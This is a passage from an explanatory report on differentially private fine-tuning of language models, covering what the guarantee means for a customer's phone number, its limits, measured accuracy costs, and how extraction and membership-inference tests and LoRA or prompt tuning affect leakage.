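Charles and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, fine-tuning a 350-million-parameter model on about 136 million posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They also used 708,241 news articles, treating each of 8,759 websites as a user. Despite the noise, the fine-tuned models predicted text better than the base model in every setting tested. Sampling users usually worked better than capping, especially with a large computing budget.

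For the news result, Charles and colleagues calculated the noise as if the dataset had ten times as many websites as it did, because the real number was small. A company with only a few thousand customers would have to add more noise than they did or accept a larger ε. For customer-level DP, the number of customers matters at least as much as the number of tickets. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, the best use of a fixed computing budget was to include more users in each batch, up to about 512, before taking more than one post from each.

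There is no settled rule for the cap. Charles and colleagues recommend the median number of records per user, which worked well on both of their datasets. The median in the Enron data is two, but Chua and colleagues got better results with caps of five or ten. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that when a company samples customers instead of records, using more of each customer's records hardly changes ε for the same number of steps and customers per batch.

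### What the guarantee means for a phone number

Suppose someone attacks a model that trained on none of Marta Quill's records. It holds nothing specific to her phone number, so the attacker can do no better than guess from whatever else they know. Let κ be the chance that such a guess is right. "The attack outputs her number" is an outcome like any other, so DP limits how much more likely it becomes when the model does train on her record:

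> chance of extraction ≤ δ + e^ε × κ

The attacker can send any number of prompts and see the model's token probabilities. What matters is how many guesses they end up with. If there are ten million equally likely numbers and the attacker makes one guess, κ is one in ten million. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the bound is

> 0.00001 + 148.4 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.000025

This is 0.0025%, or about one chance in 40,000. A list of 1,000 guesses would raise κ to one in 10,000 and the bound to about 1.5%.

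The next table shows the bound for one guess, again with δ = 0.00001.

| Equally likely values | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 (a phone number in a known area code) | 0.001% | 0.0025% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 (its last four digits) | 0.03% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 100 (a diagnosis from a short list) | 2.7% | No useful limit | No useful limit |

For a secret with 100 likely values, the bound e^ε × κ is 1.48 at ε = 5, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. A sharper version of the bound gives 99.3%, so DP guarantees almost nothing at this ε. At ε = 1, the same secret gets real protection.

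The figure also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Swanberg and colleagues use a version of DP in which D′ replaces the customer's record with a different one, whereas the version above removes it. Their formula limits the attacker's chance of success to 60% for 100 values at ε = 5. This is lower than 99.3%, but still sixty times the attacker's chance without the model.

Che and colleagues proved in August 2026 exactly where this protection stops. Suppose the company wants the chance of extraction to stay below some level τ, which can be at most 50%. Leaving δ aside, the secret's unpredictability in bits must be at least

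> ε × log₂ e + log₂(number of guesses ÷ τ)

For ε = 5, one guess and τ = 1%, this comes to 7.2 + 6.6 ≈ 13.9 bits, or about 14,800 equally likely values. A seven-digit number has 23.3 bits, which is well above the threshold, and a four-digit number has 13.3 bits, which is slightly below it. When all the values are equally likely, the threshold is exact, meaning that for any secret below it some DP algorithm would leak more than τ. That algorithm could be artificial, so falling below the threshold doesn't show that DP-SGD would leak the secret.

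Repeating a secret raises the threshold. If k records contain the secret and DP protects only single records, the first term becomes kε × log₂ e, so each copy adds 7.2 bits at ε = 5. A seven-digit number still passes with two copies but fails with three. For Marta Quill's ten tickets, the threshold would be about 79 bits. At ε = 1 it would be 21 bits, and her number would pass.

Che and colleagues also calculated the most that k copies can raise any memorization score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the model gives the correct token. At ε = 1, the maximum increase is 0.46 for one copy, 0.63 for two and 0.99 for ten. The usual estimate for two copies is 0.76, so repetition weakens the protection a little less than researchers had assumed, but ten copies can still remove nearly all of it.

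### Does DP prevent extraction?

The threshold is compatible with the finding by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, that DP doesn't rule out extraction. If a model trained with DP still outputs a secret more often than the chosen limit, the secret must have been easier to guess than the threshold allows, as their examples of extractable text were. So DP prevents extraction of a random account number if a single unit of protection covers every record containing it, but it may not prevent extraction of details that are easy to guess.

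Liu and colleagues raise another objection, which the threshold doesn't resolve. The company has to know κ to use the bound, and nobody can calculate κ reliably for ordinary language. It is easy to calculate for a phone number, but for a sentence about someone's illness it depends on how people write, how common the illness is and what the attacker has already heard. The company can therefore state the protection precisely for account numbers but only roughly for the rest of a ticket.

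A large ε doesn't mean attacks will succeed, either. According to Swanberg and colleagues, DP-SGD has stopped the best reconstruction attacks even with ε between 100 and a billion, where the formal guarantee is worthless. Those attacks were meant to recover whole training examples, which are very hard to guess. A future attack, or one aimed at a secret that is easier to guess, might do better.

### What lies outside the promise

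Customer-level differential privacy covers only the records that the company attributes to a customer. If Marta Quill's brother writes to the provider about her dialysis machine, the company attributes that ticket to him. Removing all ten of her tickets from the training data would leave his in, so a model could reveal that she has the machine without violating her differential privacy guarantee.

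*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in emails. In one example, Alice writes to Bob that she hopes his recovery from surgery is going well. If the company attributes each email only to its sender, the message counts as Alice's, and Bob has no protection. Ganesh and colleagues attribute it to both. The company then trains on a selection of emails in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times.

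Finding the largest such selection is computationally hard, so they use a quick method that goes through the emails and keeps each one that fits. This favours emails with few recipients, which may make the training data less representative. The approach also needs a list of the people each record concerns. Email headers provide one, but support tickets don't list everyone they mention, such as a customer's sister.

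DP is also designed to let the model learn general patterns. If everyone else in Marta Quill's building complains that the connection drops after eight, the model can learn this from them. Anyone who knows where she lives can then conclude that hers drops too, and her own ticket makes almost no difference to that conclusion.

The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the company supplies after training. If the support software puts a customer's phone number into the prompt, a model trained with perfect privacy can still repeat it to the wrong person. Differential privacy doesn't control who handles the raw tickets either, such as a cloud provider that trains or runs the model.

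### Does public pretraining undermine the guarantee?

DP fine-tuning almost always starts from a base model trained on public text without DP, and this pretraining greatly improves accuracy. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites an example from image recognition. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, the best model trained only on private data got about 39% right at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on four billion web images and then fine-tuned with DP got 86.8% right at ε = 1. For language models, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the loss of accuracy from DP fine-tuning as modest.

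Tramèr and colleagues object to calling the result private, because text on the web can be sensitive, and people often didn't post it themselves or expect it to be used to train a model. If Marta Quill's number is on an old forum page, the base model may have memorized it, and fine-tuning with DP doesn't remove it. The model could then output her number without violating the guarantee, which covers only the dataset the company chose to protect.

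The formal guarantee still holds despite this objection. The base model is the same whether or not her ticket is in the fine-tuning data, so the comparison between D and D′ is still valid. But overlap can raise κ, the attacker's chance of success without her ticket. If the base model can already produce her number, that chance is high, and the promise that her ticket adds little is true but doesn't help her. A company should therefore describe its fine-tuning as private, but not the model itself.

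Tramèr and colleagues also argue that tests make DP fine-tuning look more useful than it is, because their "private" data often closely resembles the public pretraining data. Real medical records may resemble it less. Charles and colleagues partly addressed this by removing near-copies of their fine-tuning data from the pretraining text, along with all pages from the same websites. DP fine-tuning still improved on the base model. They also point out that overlap can hide the benefit of fine-tuning, because the base model has already learned much of what the private data would teach it. Their data still came from the public web, so the result may not hold for hospital letters.

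Developers could instead pretrain only on carefully chosen text or text used with consent, or they could also use differential privacy in pretraining, as VaultGemma's developers did. But VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual sequences of text, so it is weaker for someone whose details appear in many sequences, just as a per-ticket guarantee is weaker for a customer with fifty tickets.

How much the fine-tuning data leaks seems to depend more on whether it resembles the pretraining data than on whether the two overlap. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* tested this with Pythia 1B. At ε = 8, a strong membership attack had an average AUC of 0.78 on fine-tuning data that resembled the pretraining text and 0.73 on data that didn't. Text that had been in the pretraining data leaked no more than unseen text from the same source (0.76 against 0.77).

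The effect is less consistent than those averages suggest. With LoRA, the AUC was 0.71 for similar data and 0.64 for dissimilar data, but training only the model's last layer reversed the order, with 0.70 for similar data and 0.87 for dissimilar data. All of these scores are consistent with the guarantee, because ε = 8 permits almost perfect membership inference.

The results at ε = 0.1 are harder to explain. The average AUCs were 0.64 and 0.61, but if members and non-members come from a random split, a correct guarantee should keep the expected AUC to about 0.55 at most. Either the training did not meet its stated ε, or something other than leakage raised the scores, such as differences between the two groups of text. The reference model could also have contributed, because it trained on another part of the same dataset. Until someone identifies the cause, the benchmark is only weak evidence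 that resemblance to pretraining data makes DP less effective.

A company can check for the more serious problem by running its extraction test on the base model before fine-tuning. If the base model already produces a customer's real phone number more often than guessing would explain, no choice of ε will protect that number.

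## What does differentially private fine-tuning cost in accuracy?

The noise added during training to hide Marta Quill's phone number also hides useful information that appears in only a few tickets. The loss of accuracy varies widely. In recent experiments by Noor and colleagues, one model lost about eight percentage points on a language-understanding task, while another scored not far above chance.

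### Clipping and noise, separately and together

Noor and colleagues measured the effects of clipping and noise separately, using the planted email addresses and phone numbers described earlier. They fine-tuned each model normally, then with clipping alone, and then with clipping and enough noise for ε = 5.

They also measured accuracy on tasks in the training data. One was MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score about 33%.

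| Model | MNLI, normal | MNLI, clipping | MNLI, ε = 5 | Secrets extracted at 50 copies, normal | Clipping | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% |

Clipping alone did little or no harm to accuracy, but it did not prevent leaks when secrets were repeated many times. With ten copies of a secret, it cut the extraction rate from 64.4% to 2.2% for Llama and from 88.1% to 40.8% for Gemma 2. With fifty copies, both models still leaked every secret. Clipping increased leakage from Gemma 3 at fifty copies, perhaps because it helped that model learn everything better, including the secrets.

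With noise added, the researchers extracted no secrets in 9,600 attempts (800 secrets, four models and three training runs). Drawing ten random samples per secret also extracted none. Of the 9,600 attempts, 960 targeted secrets with fifty copies, for which the per-record guarantee is nearly meaningless. If those 960 attempts were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true extraction rate for such secrets was below about 0.3%, but they aren't fully independent because the same 80 secrets appeared in all twelve runs.

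Someone who held the weights might still be able to detect the secret with fifty copies, even though the model never output it. The noise differs at every step and partly cancels out, so after n steps its total size in any one direction is only about √n times that of a single step. Contributions from copies of the same secret can add up without canceling. Over about 3,900 steps, the secret with fifty copies appeared 150 times. With a noise multiplier of 1, it could contribute up to 150 units against noise of about 62, while a secret with one copy could contribute at most 3. These are upper limits because the real contributions don't all point the same way.

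### Did the models leak less because they learned less?

Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and a batch size of 64 in all three conditions, so that only the privacy method differed. This isolates the effect of the noise, but the settings may suit normal training much better than DP. The researchers also trained the models with settings chosen separately for each one, based on its accuracy on held-out data:

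| Model | MNLI, normal | MNLI, ε = 5 | All PII in a passage listed exactly, normal | Listed exactly, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5% | 47.2% | 94.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.2% | 79.2% | 97.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 80.6% | 72.4% | 95.0% | 69.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 59.9% | 36.7% | 92.2% | 61.3% |

For two of the models, better settings reduced the accuracy loss on MNLI from 13 and 17 points to about 8, and extraction remained at zero. Llama didn't benefit. The last two columns show a larger accuracy loss on a task where every character has to be right, which is a concern for a company that wants a model to copy account numbers from tickets into a form.

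The DP models' lower accuracy suggests that they may have shown no leaks because they fitted the data less well. Stopping training early would also reduce both accuracy and leakage, and would be much simpler than DP. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* reports a case where a worse fit to the data made a model trained without DP look safer than one trained with it. When Pythia 1.4B was fine-tuned with LoRA on summaries of chat conversations, a membership attack had an AUC of 0.53 without DP and 0.79 at ε = 8.

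A fair test would therefore compare models at equal accuracy. The company would save copies of the model throughout a normal training run, pick the one whose accuracy matches the DP model's, and attack both. If neither leaked, DP would have added only its formal guarantee, which is weak for a secret with fifty copies. If only the normally trained copy leaked, the noise would have prevented a leak that early stopping could not.

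Noor and colleagues didn't run this comparison, but their results suggest that DP did more than slow down learning. VaultGemma fine-tuned without DP scored only 54.1% on MNLI but leaked 45.8% of the fifty-copy secrets, while Gemma 2 fine-tuned with DP scored 73.8% and leaked none. This evidence is indirect, because the models differ and a low MNLI score doesn't show how well a model learned the secrets.

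### How much the choice of ε matters

In Noor and colleagues' second set of runs, MNLI accuracy changed by at most about two points between ε = 3 and ε = 8, and extraction stayed at zero. Accuracy falls faster at stricter settings (lower ε). *JUMP* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked words over several passes, after using LoRA to fine-tune it on scientific papers.

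| ε | Perplexity (lower is better) | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 4.66 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 7.05 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 7.89 | 0.514 |
| 1 | 18.67 | 0.502 |

Lowering ε from 20 to 1 more than doubled perplexity and barely changed the attack's success. The formal guarantee at ε = 20 is almost meaningless, even though a company looking only at these attack results would choose that value. The reason to choose a smaller ε is to protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet or that are stronger than those in the experiment. The stated ε values are approximate because the privacy calculation used a simplified model of how the software drew its batches.

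### Why two attacks on the same models gave different results

The Pythia benchmark shows that how far an attack's failure can be trusted depends heavily on the attack's reference model. The benchmark covers Pythia 1B fine-tuned by four methods: training all the weights, training only the last layer, LoRA, and prefix tuning, which trains a set of extra vectors placed before the input. It tests these models with the Robust Membership Inference Attack, which compares a text's loss under the target model with its loss under a reference model and checks whether the result is unusual compared with other texts.

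The stronger version used a reference model fine-tuned in the same way on another part of the same dataset. The weaker one used the original Pythia 1B. These are the average AUCs across the four methods:

| Fine-tuning data | Reference model | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the pretraining text | Fine-tuned on similar data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Unlike the pretraining text | Base model | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
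| Like the pretraining text | Fine-tuned on similar data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Like the pretraining text | Base model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

At ε = 8, a company using the weaker attack would have concluded that the first set of models leaked nothing. Suppose that fine-tuning on chat summaries lowers the loss by 0.3 to 0.7 per token, depending on how unfamiliar each summary was to the base model, and that under DP the loss drops only 0.01 more for members than for non-members. That difference is hard to detect in a comparison with the base model, because the drop varies far more than 0.01 from text to text. A reference model that has already learned to write chat summaries shows nearly the same large drop on each text, so comparing against it cancels most of this variation and makes the small difference easier to detect.

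The score of 0.73 at ε = 8 probably overstates the leakage, though. The 0.61 at ε = 0.1 is higher than a correct guarantee should allow, as the previous section explained, and whatever raised that score may also have raised the one at ε = 8. For example, if the reference model had trained on some of the texts used as non-members, its loss on them would be lower, and the attack could separate members from non-members even if the target model leaked nothing. The true score at ε = 8 could therefore be anywhere between 0.51 and 0.73. This also weakens the benchmark's case for using an ε below 0.1, at which few companies could train a useful model.

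The same problem affects Noor and colleagues' membership results. Their attack, Window-Based Comparison, also uses the base model as its reference. Its AUCs on models trained with DP were between 0.45 and 0.50, which is what we would expect if the models leaked nothing, but also if they leaked a little and the attack was too weak to detect it. Noor and colleagues' extraction results don't depend on a reference model.

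A company can run the stronger test on its own model more easily than most attackers could, because it has plenty of similar tickets. It would need to split them randomly into three groups: one to train the model, one to train the reference model, and one to serve as non-members for both.

The benchmark's canary results were more reassuring. With random canaries and data unlike the pretraining text, average exposure fell from 4.70 bits without DP to 1.64 at ε = 8, close to the 1.44 expected by chance. This test also used no reference model, so it could have missed a weak effect.

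### Early results, and the importance of batch size

Around 2021, two groups showed that large language models could be fine-tuned with differential privacy (DP) without the severe loss of accuracy researchers had once expected. Xuechen Li and colleagues found that much of the loss came from using settings designed for training without DP, and that large batches and higher learning rates avoided a good part of it. Da Yu and colleagues got strong results by training small adapters such as LoRA.

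Both groups worked with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that is good at classifying text. *FIBER* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues reached 86.8% accuracy on MNLI at ε = 1 and 89.0% at ε = 6.7. Its new training algorithm raised these figures to 88.8% and 89.7%. The improvement was larger at ε = 1, the stricter privacy setting, where there was more noise.

These scores are far above the 79.2% that Noor and colleagues' best model achieved at ε = 5, even though that model is several times as large. RoBERTa may suit the task better, but the amount of data probably matters too, because a pattern that appears in more records can be easier to distinguish from the noise added for privacy. Experiments on MNLI normally use all of its roughly 393,000 training examples, whereas Noor and colleagues used 20,000.

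Batch size matters for a similar reason. A larger batch dilutes the noise in the average gradient, which is

> noise multiplier × clipping norm ÷ batch size

With a noise multiplier and clipping norm of 1, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.016 for a batch of 64 and 0.00024 for a batch of 4,096. But larger batches use each ticket in a larger share of the steps, so the company has to raise the noise multiplier or take fewer steps to keep the same ε. The reduction in noise usually outweighs this, but every step also requires much more computation.

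A small company may have too few records to benefit. If the internet provider has 10,000 tickets, a batch of 4,096 contains 41% of them, so its customers get little of the extra privacy that comes from leaving most records out of each step.

### Finding a learning rate without spending the privacy budget

The best learning rate for DP training often differs from the one for normal training, and finding it usually takes several training runs. Each run on the private records adds to the total ε, even if the company discards the resulting model.

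When training without DP, developers often save computation by finding a good learning rate on a small model and scaling it for a larger one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the usual scaling rule fails under DP. Clipping limits the gradient to the same length whatever the model's size, but DP-SGD adds noise to every number in a weight matrix, and the noise's combined effect grows with the square root of the matrix's width. If a model is four times as wide, the useful part of each update is half as large relative to the noise. Changing the learning rate can't correct this because it multiplies the useful part and the noise by the same amount.

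They solve this by making the small model's training as noisy as the large model's. They adjust the small model's noise and clipping until the ratio of noise to gradient matches in every layer, find the learning rate that works best with those settings, and then scale it separately for each layer of the large model. In their tests, which went up to GPT-2, this matched or beat tuning each model individually. The method mainly saves computation, because trial runs on a small model still use up some of the privacy budget if they involve real customer records. A company could avoid this privacy loss by tuning on public text that resembles its tickets.

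Tuning the training settings can also increase leakage. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with the same ε and δ but different settings memorized very different amounts. Choosing the settings with the best accuracy often led to more memorization. The formal guarantee still held, but as the previous section showed, a guarantee at a typical ε allows large differences between models. A company that tunes its settings should repeat its extraction tests on the final model, because earlier results may no longer apply.

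### Training fewer weights

*PrivMedChat* (2026), a paper on medical chatbots, explains that LoRA reduces the memory needed for DP training, makes it quicker to compute a separate gradient for each record, and leaves fewer numbers that need noise. The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on how many weights the company trains.

Full fine-tuning adds much more noise than LoRA because it trains more parameters. For Pythia 1B, full fine-tuning adjusts about a billion parameters and LoRA about a million. With a noise multiplier and clipping norm of 1, the noise added at each step has a total length of about 31,600 for full fine-tuning and 1,000 for LoRA, while each record's gradient has a length of at most 1. In practice, full fine-tuning isn't 30 times worse, because much of its noise falls in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions.

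In the Pythia benchmark, LoRA also seems to leak less than full fine-tuning for the same quality. On computer code at ε = 8, both methods reached a perplexity of 4.8, but the attack's AUC was 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning. On German encyclopedia articles the gap was smaller, with AUCs of 0.77 for LoRA and 0.82 for full fine-tuning. Both methods were tested with the same attack, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

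Even smaller adapters may work better still. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) describes one with only 65,600 trainable parameters, which had lower perplexity than LoRA at every ε tested, on both Enron emails and newspaper text. Full fine-tuning was best without DP, but its lead shrank considerably with DP noise. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that training only some of the layers, which adds a step to the process, raised RoBERTa-large's average accuracy at ε = 1 slightly, from 73.52% to 74.51%.

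### Learning how much to clip

In standard DP-SGD, the clipping norm and noise level stay fixed throughout training, although gradients change as the model learns and differ between layers. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) trained a second, much smaller model to adjust these settings during fine-tuning. Every few dozen steps, the smaller model received statistics about recent gradients and losses, then set a new clipping norm for each LoRA matrix pair and an overall noise level. Its reward was higher when the language model improved a lot for a small increase in ε.

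One study tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters on descriptions of about 100,000 hospital stays by patients with diabetes. Its method reduced perplexity by 5.4% on average compared with the best of seven other DP methods. Most of this improvement came from GPT-2 at ε = 0.5, where perplexity fell from 2.138 to 1.487. On Mistral 7B, the largest model, the reduction was 2% or less. The method also brought Mistral to the same quality in 29 minutes instead of 164 on a single graphics card.

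The privacy guarantee has a serious problem, however, because the statistics that guide the adjustments are calculated from the private records without added noise. One unusual patient could therefore change the clipping norm used in later steps, and so the final model, and the calculation of ε doesn't account for this. The real privacy loss could be larger than the stated one. The attacks don't settle whether it is, because the membership attack used only the raw loss, and the canary test looked for ten secrets among 4,000 short samples.

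The records were also unusually predictable, which is why the perplexities are so low. Software had generated them from a table using fixed sentences such as "gender is Male". Real support tickets vary much more, so the gains might be different.

### Factual errors in a larger model

Perplexity can fail to reflect some of the accuracy lost to DP. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. They used LoRA and batches of 4,096 sequences, which suited DP better than Noor and colleagues' settings. Each model took about 24 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. That would be roughly $50 at a rental price of about $2 an hour, so computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company training a model of this size.

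The researchers gave the models article titles and asked them to write the articles. They then used another language model to split each generated article into separate claims and check each claim against the real article. The test articles appeared after GPT-J's pretraining.

| Model | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
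| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Compared with normal fine-tuning, DP at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by six points on AI topics and by less than three on science. Normal fine-tuning had raised accuracy by only four or five points, so DP removed most or all of that gain. On science topics, the DP model at ε = 16 often had a lower perplexity than the normally trained one but got more facts wrong, because it had learned how such articles are written but not the facts in them.

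Human raters saw the same pattern in 30 pairs of articles on AI topics. In the half where both models did relatively well, the source supported 54% of the normal model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model trained at ε = 16. The raters often disagreed with the automatic checker about which claims the source supported, so the exact percentages in the table are uncertain.

DP didn't seem to damage what GPT-J already knew, since its accuracy on articles from its pretraining data was about the same with and without DP. The main loss was in learning new facts. In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 epochs. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch, but at ε = 13 or below, it didn't learn even those that appeared 60 times per epoch.

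That threshold would probably be lower in a larger dataset, because this one had only about 580 examples per epoch and the noise was large by comparison. Some loss of this kind is still unavoidable, because DP-SGD limits how much the model can learn from a few tickets. It suppresses the reset procedure for a rare router just as it suppresses a customer's phone number. The company can supply rare product facts in the prompt or through a database of product manuals, and use DP fine-tuning to teach the model the style and routine of a support conversation.

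### Starting from a base model pretrained with DP

A company that also wants to protect the pretraining data can start from VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model from Google. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining it at ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences per batch, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens. That is roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, a huge amount of computation for such a small model.

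The developers then prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model they tested reproduced some. But it is much less capable than a comparable model trained without DP:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
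| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma about five years behind models trained without DP. Its factual recall suffered badly, as GPT-J's did. Ramesh and colleagues found that 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims about recent science topics were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the articles on those topics didn't exist when OpenAI trained it.

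Fine-tuning VaultGemma with DP as well would give a guarantee for both pretraining and fine-tuning, but in Noor and colleagues' experiments the resulting model's accuracy on MNLI was close to chance. For now, most companies would get better results by using DP to fine-tune a base model pretrained without it, although the guarantee would then cover only their own records.

### Results side by side

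The table below includes only experiments that compared training with and without DP. The Noor rows use the settings chosen for each model, and the GPT-2 row comes from the scrubbing experiment by Lukas and colleagues described earlier. The scores measure different things, so the rows can't be ranked by how much DP reduced performance.

| Study | Model | Task and measure | ε | Without DP | With DP | Strongest attack on the DP model |
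|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | MNLI, accuracy | 5 | 87.2% | 79.2% | Extraction from the exact prefix, up to 50 copies: 0% |
| Noor and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | MNLI, accuracy | 5 | 79.5% | 47.2% | Same attack: 0% |
| Lukas and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | Court cases, perplexity | 8 | 9 | 14 | Choosing the right name from 100: 8% |
| *JUMP* | Diffusion language model | Scientific papers, perplexity | 10 | 4.66 | 7.89 | Membership inference with a reference model: AUC 0.514 |
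| Ramesh and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | Articles on AI topics, correct claims | 8 | 37.7% | 31.6% | None |
| Sinha and colleagues | VaultGemma 1B, compared with Gemma 3 1B | TriviaQA, accuracy | 2 (pretraining) | 39.8% | 11.2% | Extraction from 50-token prefixes: none detected |

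## Can cheaper changes to training or serving reduce leakage?

A company that can't accept the accuracy loss from differential privacy can instead train fewer weights, stop training sooner, change its riskiest records or limit what users can get out of the finished model. Several of these measures have greatly reduced leakage in experiments. But almost none guarantees privacy, so low leakage in an experiment may only mean that nobody has tried a better attack.

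### LoRA or full fine-tuning

Many companies already use LoRA to save memory, so they would get any privacy benefit without changing how they train. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same news articles, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and ran their membership attack on each resulting model.

| Model | AUC, full fine-tuning | AUC, LoRA | Members found at 1% false positives, full fine-tuning | Members found, LoRA |
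|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.993 | 0.553 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.998 | 0.835 | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.999 | 0.840 | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Random guessing would find 1% of members, so LoRA almost completely protected the smallest model. Its advantage was smaller on the larger ones. The researchers tested only one LoRA setting and didn't compare how well the two versions of each model had learned to predict news. The LoRA versions may have leaked less because they learned less from the articles.

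*Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. A simple loss attack on encyclopedia text had an AUC of 0.99 against GPT-2 XL after full fine-tuning and 0.49 after LoRA. But the study used the same learning rate for both, and LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the LoRA model may hardly have changed. The study doesn't report the perplexity after full fine-tuning that would settle the question.

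*SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that full fine-tuning and LoRA brought Pythia 6.9B to the same performance, but also that LoRA caused "significant utility loss". On Llama 3.2 3B, an attack using a reference model identified 70% to 90% of the training examples after full fine-tuning and 16% to 34% after LoRA, at a 1% false positive rate. The LoRA models also predicted text less well, so some of that protection came from learning less.

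The best evidence that LoRA reduces memorization at similar task performance comes from Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. They added real clinical notes to sets of medical questions and fine-tuned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They then prompted the models with up to 500 tokens of a note and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten, with about the same accuracy on medical exams. Most of their experiments used federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging records, but LoRA also reduced memorization when they trained on all the data in one place.

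Even so, the models didn't need the clinical notes to answer exam questions. In a company's data, the tickets that contain phone numbers also teach the model how to fix routers, so learning the task and memorizing customers may be harder to separate. LoRA also didn't stop the leaks entirely. In the centralised tests, even the lowest memorization score was more than ten times the base models' scores.

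With enough training, LoRA can fail almost completely to prevent leakage. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai trained Llama 2 7B on invented names paired with random ten-digit ID numbers (*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, 2026). After 20 epochs of LoRA, an attacker who knew a name could extract an average of 9.79 of the ten digits.

The small size of a LoRA adapter doesn't prevent it from memorizing phone numbers. A random ten-digit number contains about 33 bits of information, so 10,000 of them contain about 330,000 bits. An adapter with a million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 million bits. LoRA does seem to slow memorization, at least at common settings.

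Shrinking the adapter further may help a little. Zhang and colleagues found that membership inference worked better against larger adapters. When Szep and colleagues made their adapter eight times as large, they extracted the same total number of names, but more distinct ones.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, also found less memorization with LoRA, even when they counted near-copies, and strong task performance. They report that repetition and model size, which strongly affect memorization in full fine-tuning, didn't have the same effect with LoRA. But Noor and colleagues, who also used LoRA, found that repetition greatly increased extraction.

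### Training a prompt instead of the weights

A company can keep the model's weights fixed and train only a set of vectors that the software places before every input. In P-tuning, one version of this method, a small extra network produces the vectors. Hou and colleagues compared P-tuning with LoRA on Llama 2 7B after five epochs. The AUCs below are for the most successful of four attacks on each model.

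| Training data | Perplexity, LoRA | Perplexity, P-tuning | AUC, LoRA | AUC, P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG (facts to turn into sentences) | 1.52 | 1.64 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Wikitext (encyclopedia) | 8.27 | 7.59 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| XSum (news to summarise) | 4.51 | 4.16 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

P-tuning leaked much less and predicted unseen text better on two of the three datasets. Hou and colleagues suggest that the added vectors shift the model's attention without changing how it relates the input words to one another. This would limit memorization but also make it harder to teach the model something unfamiliar.

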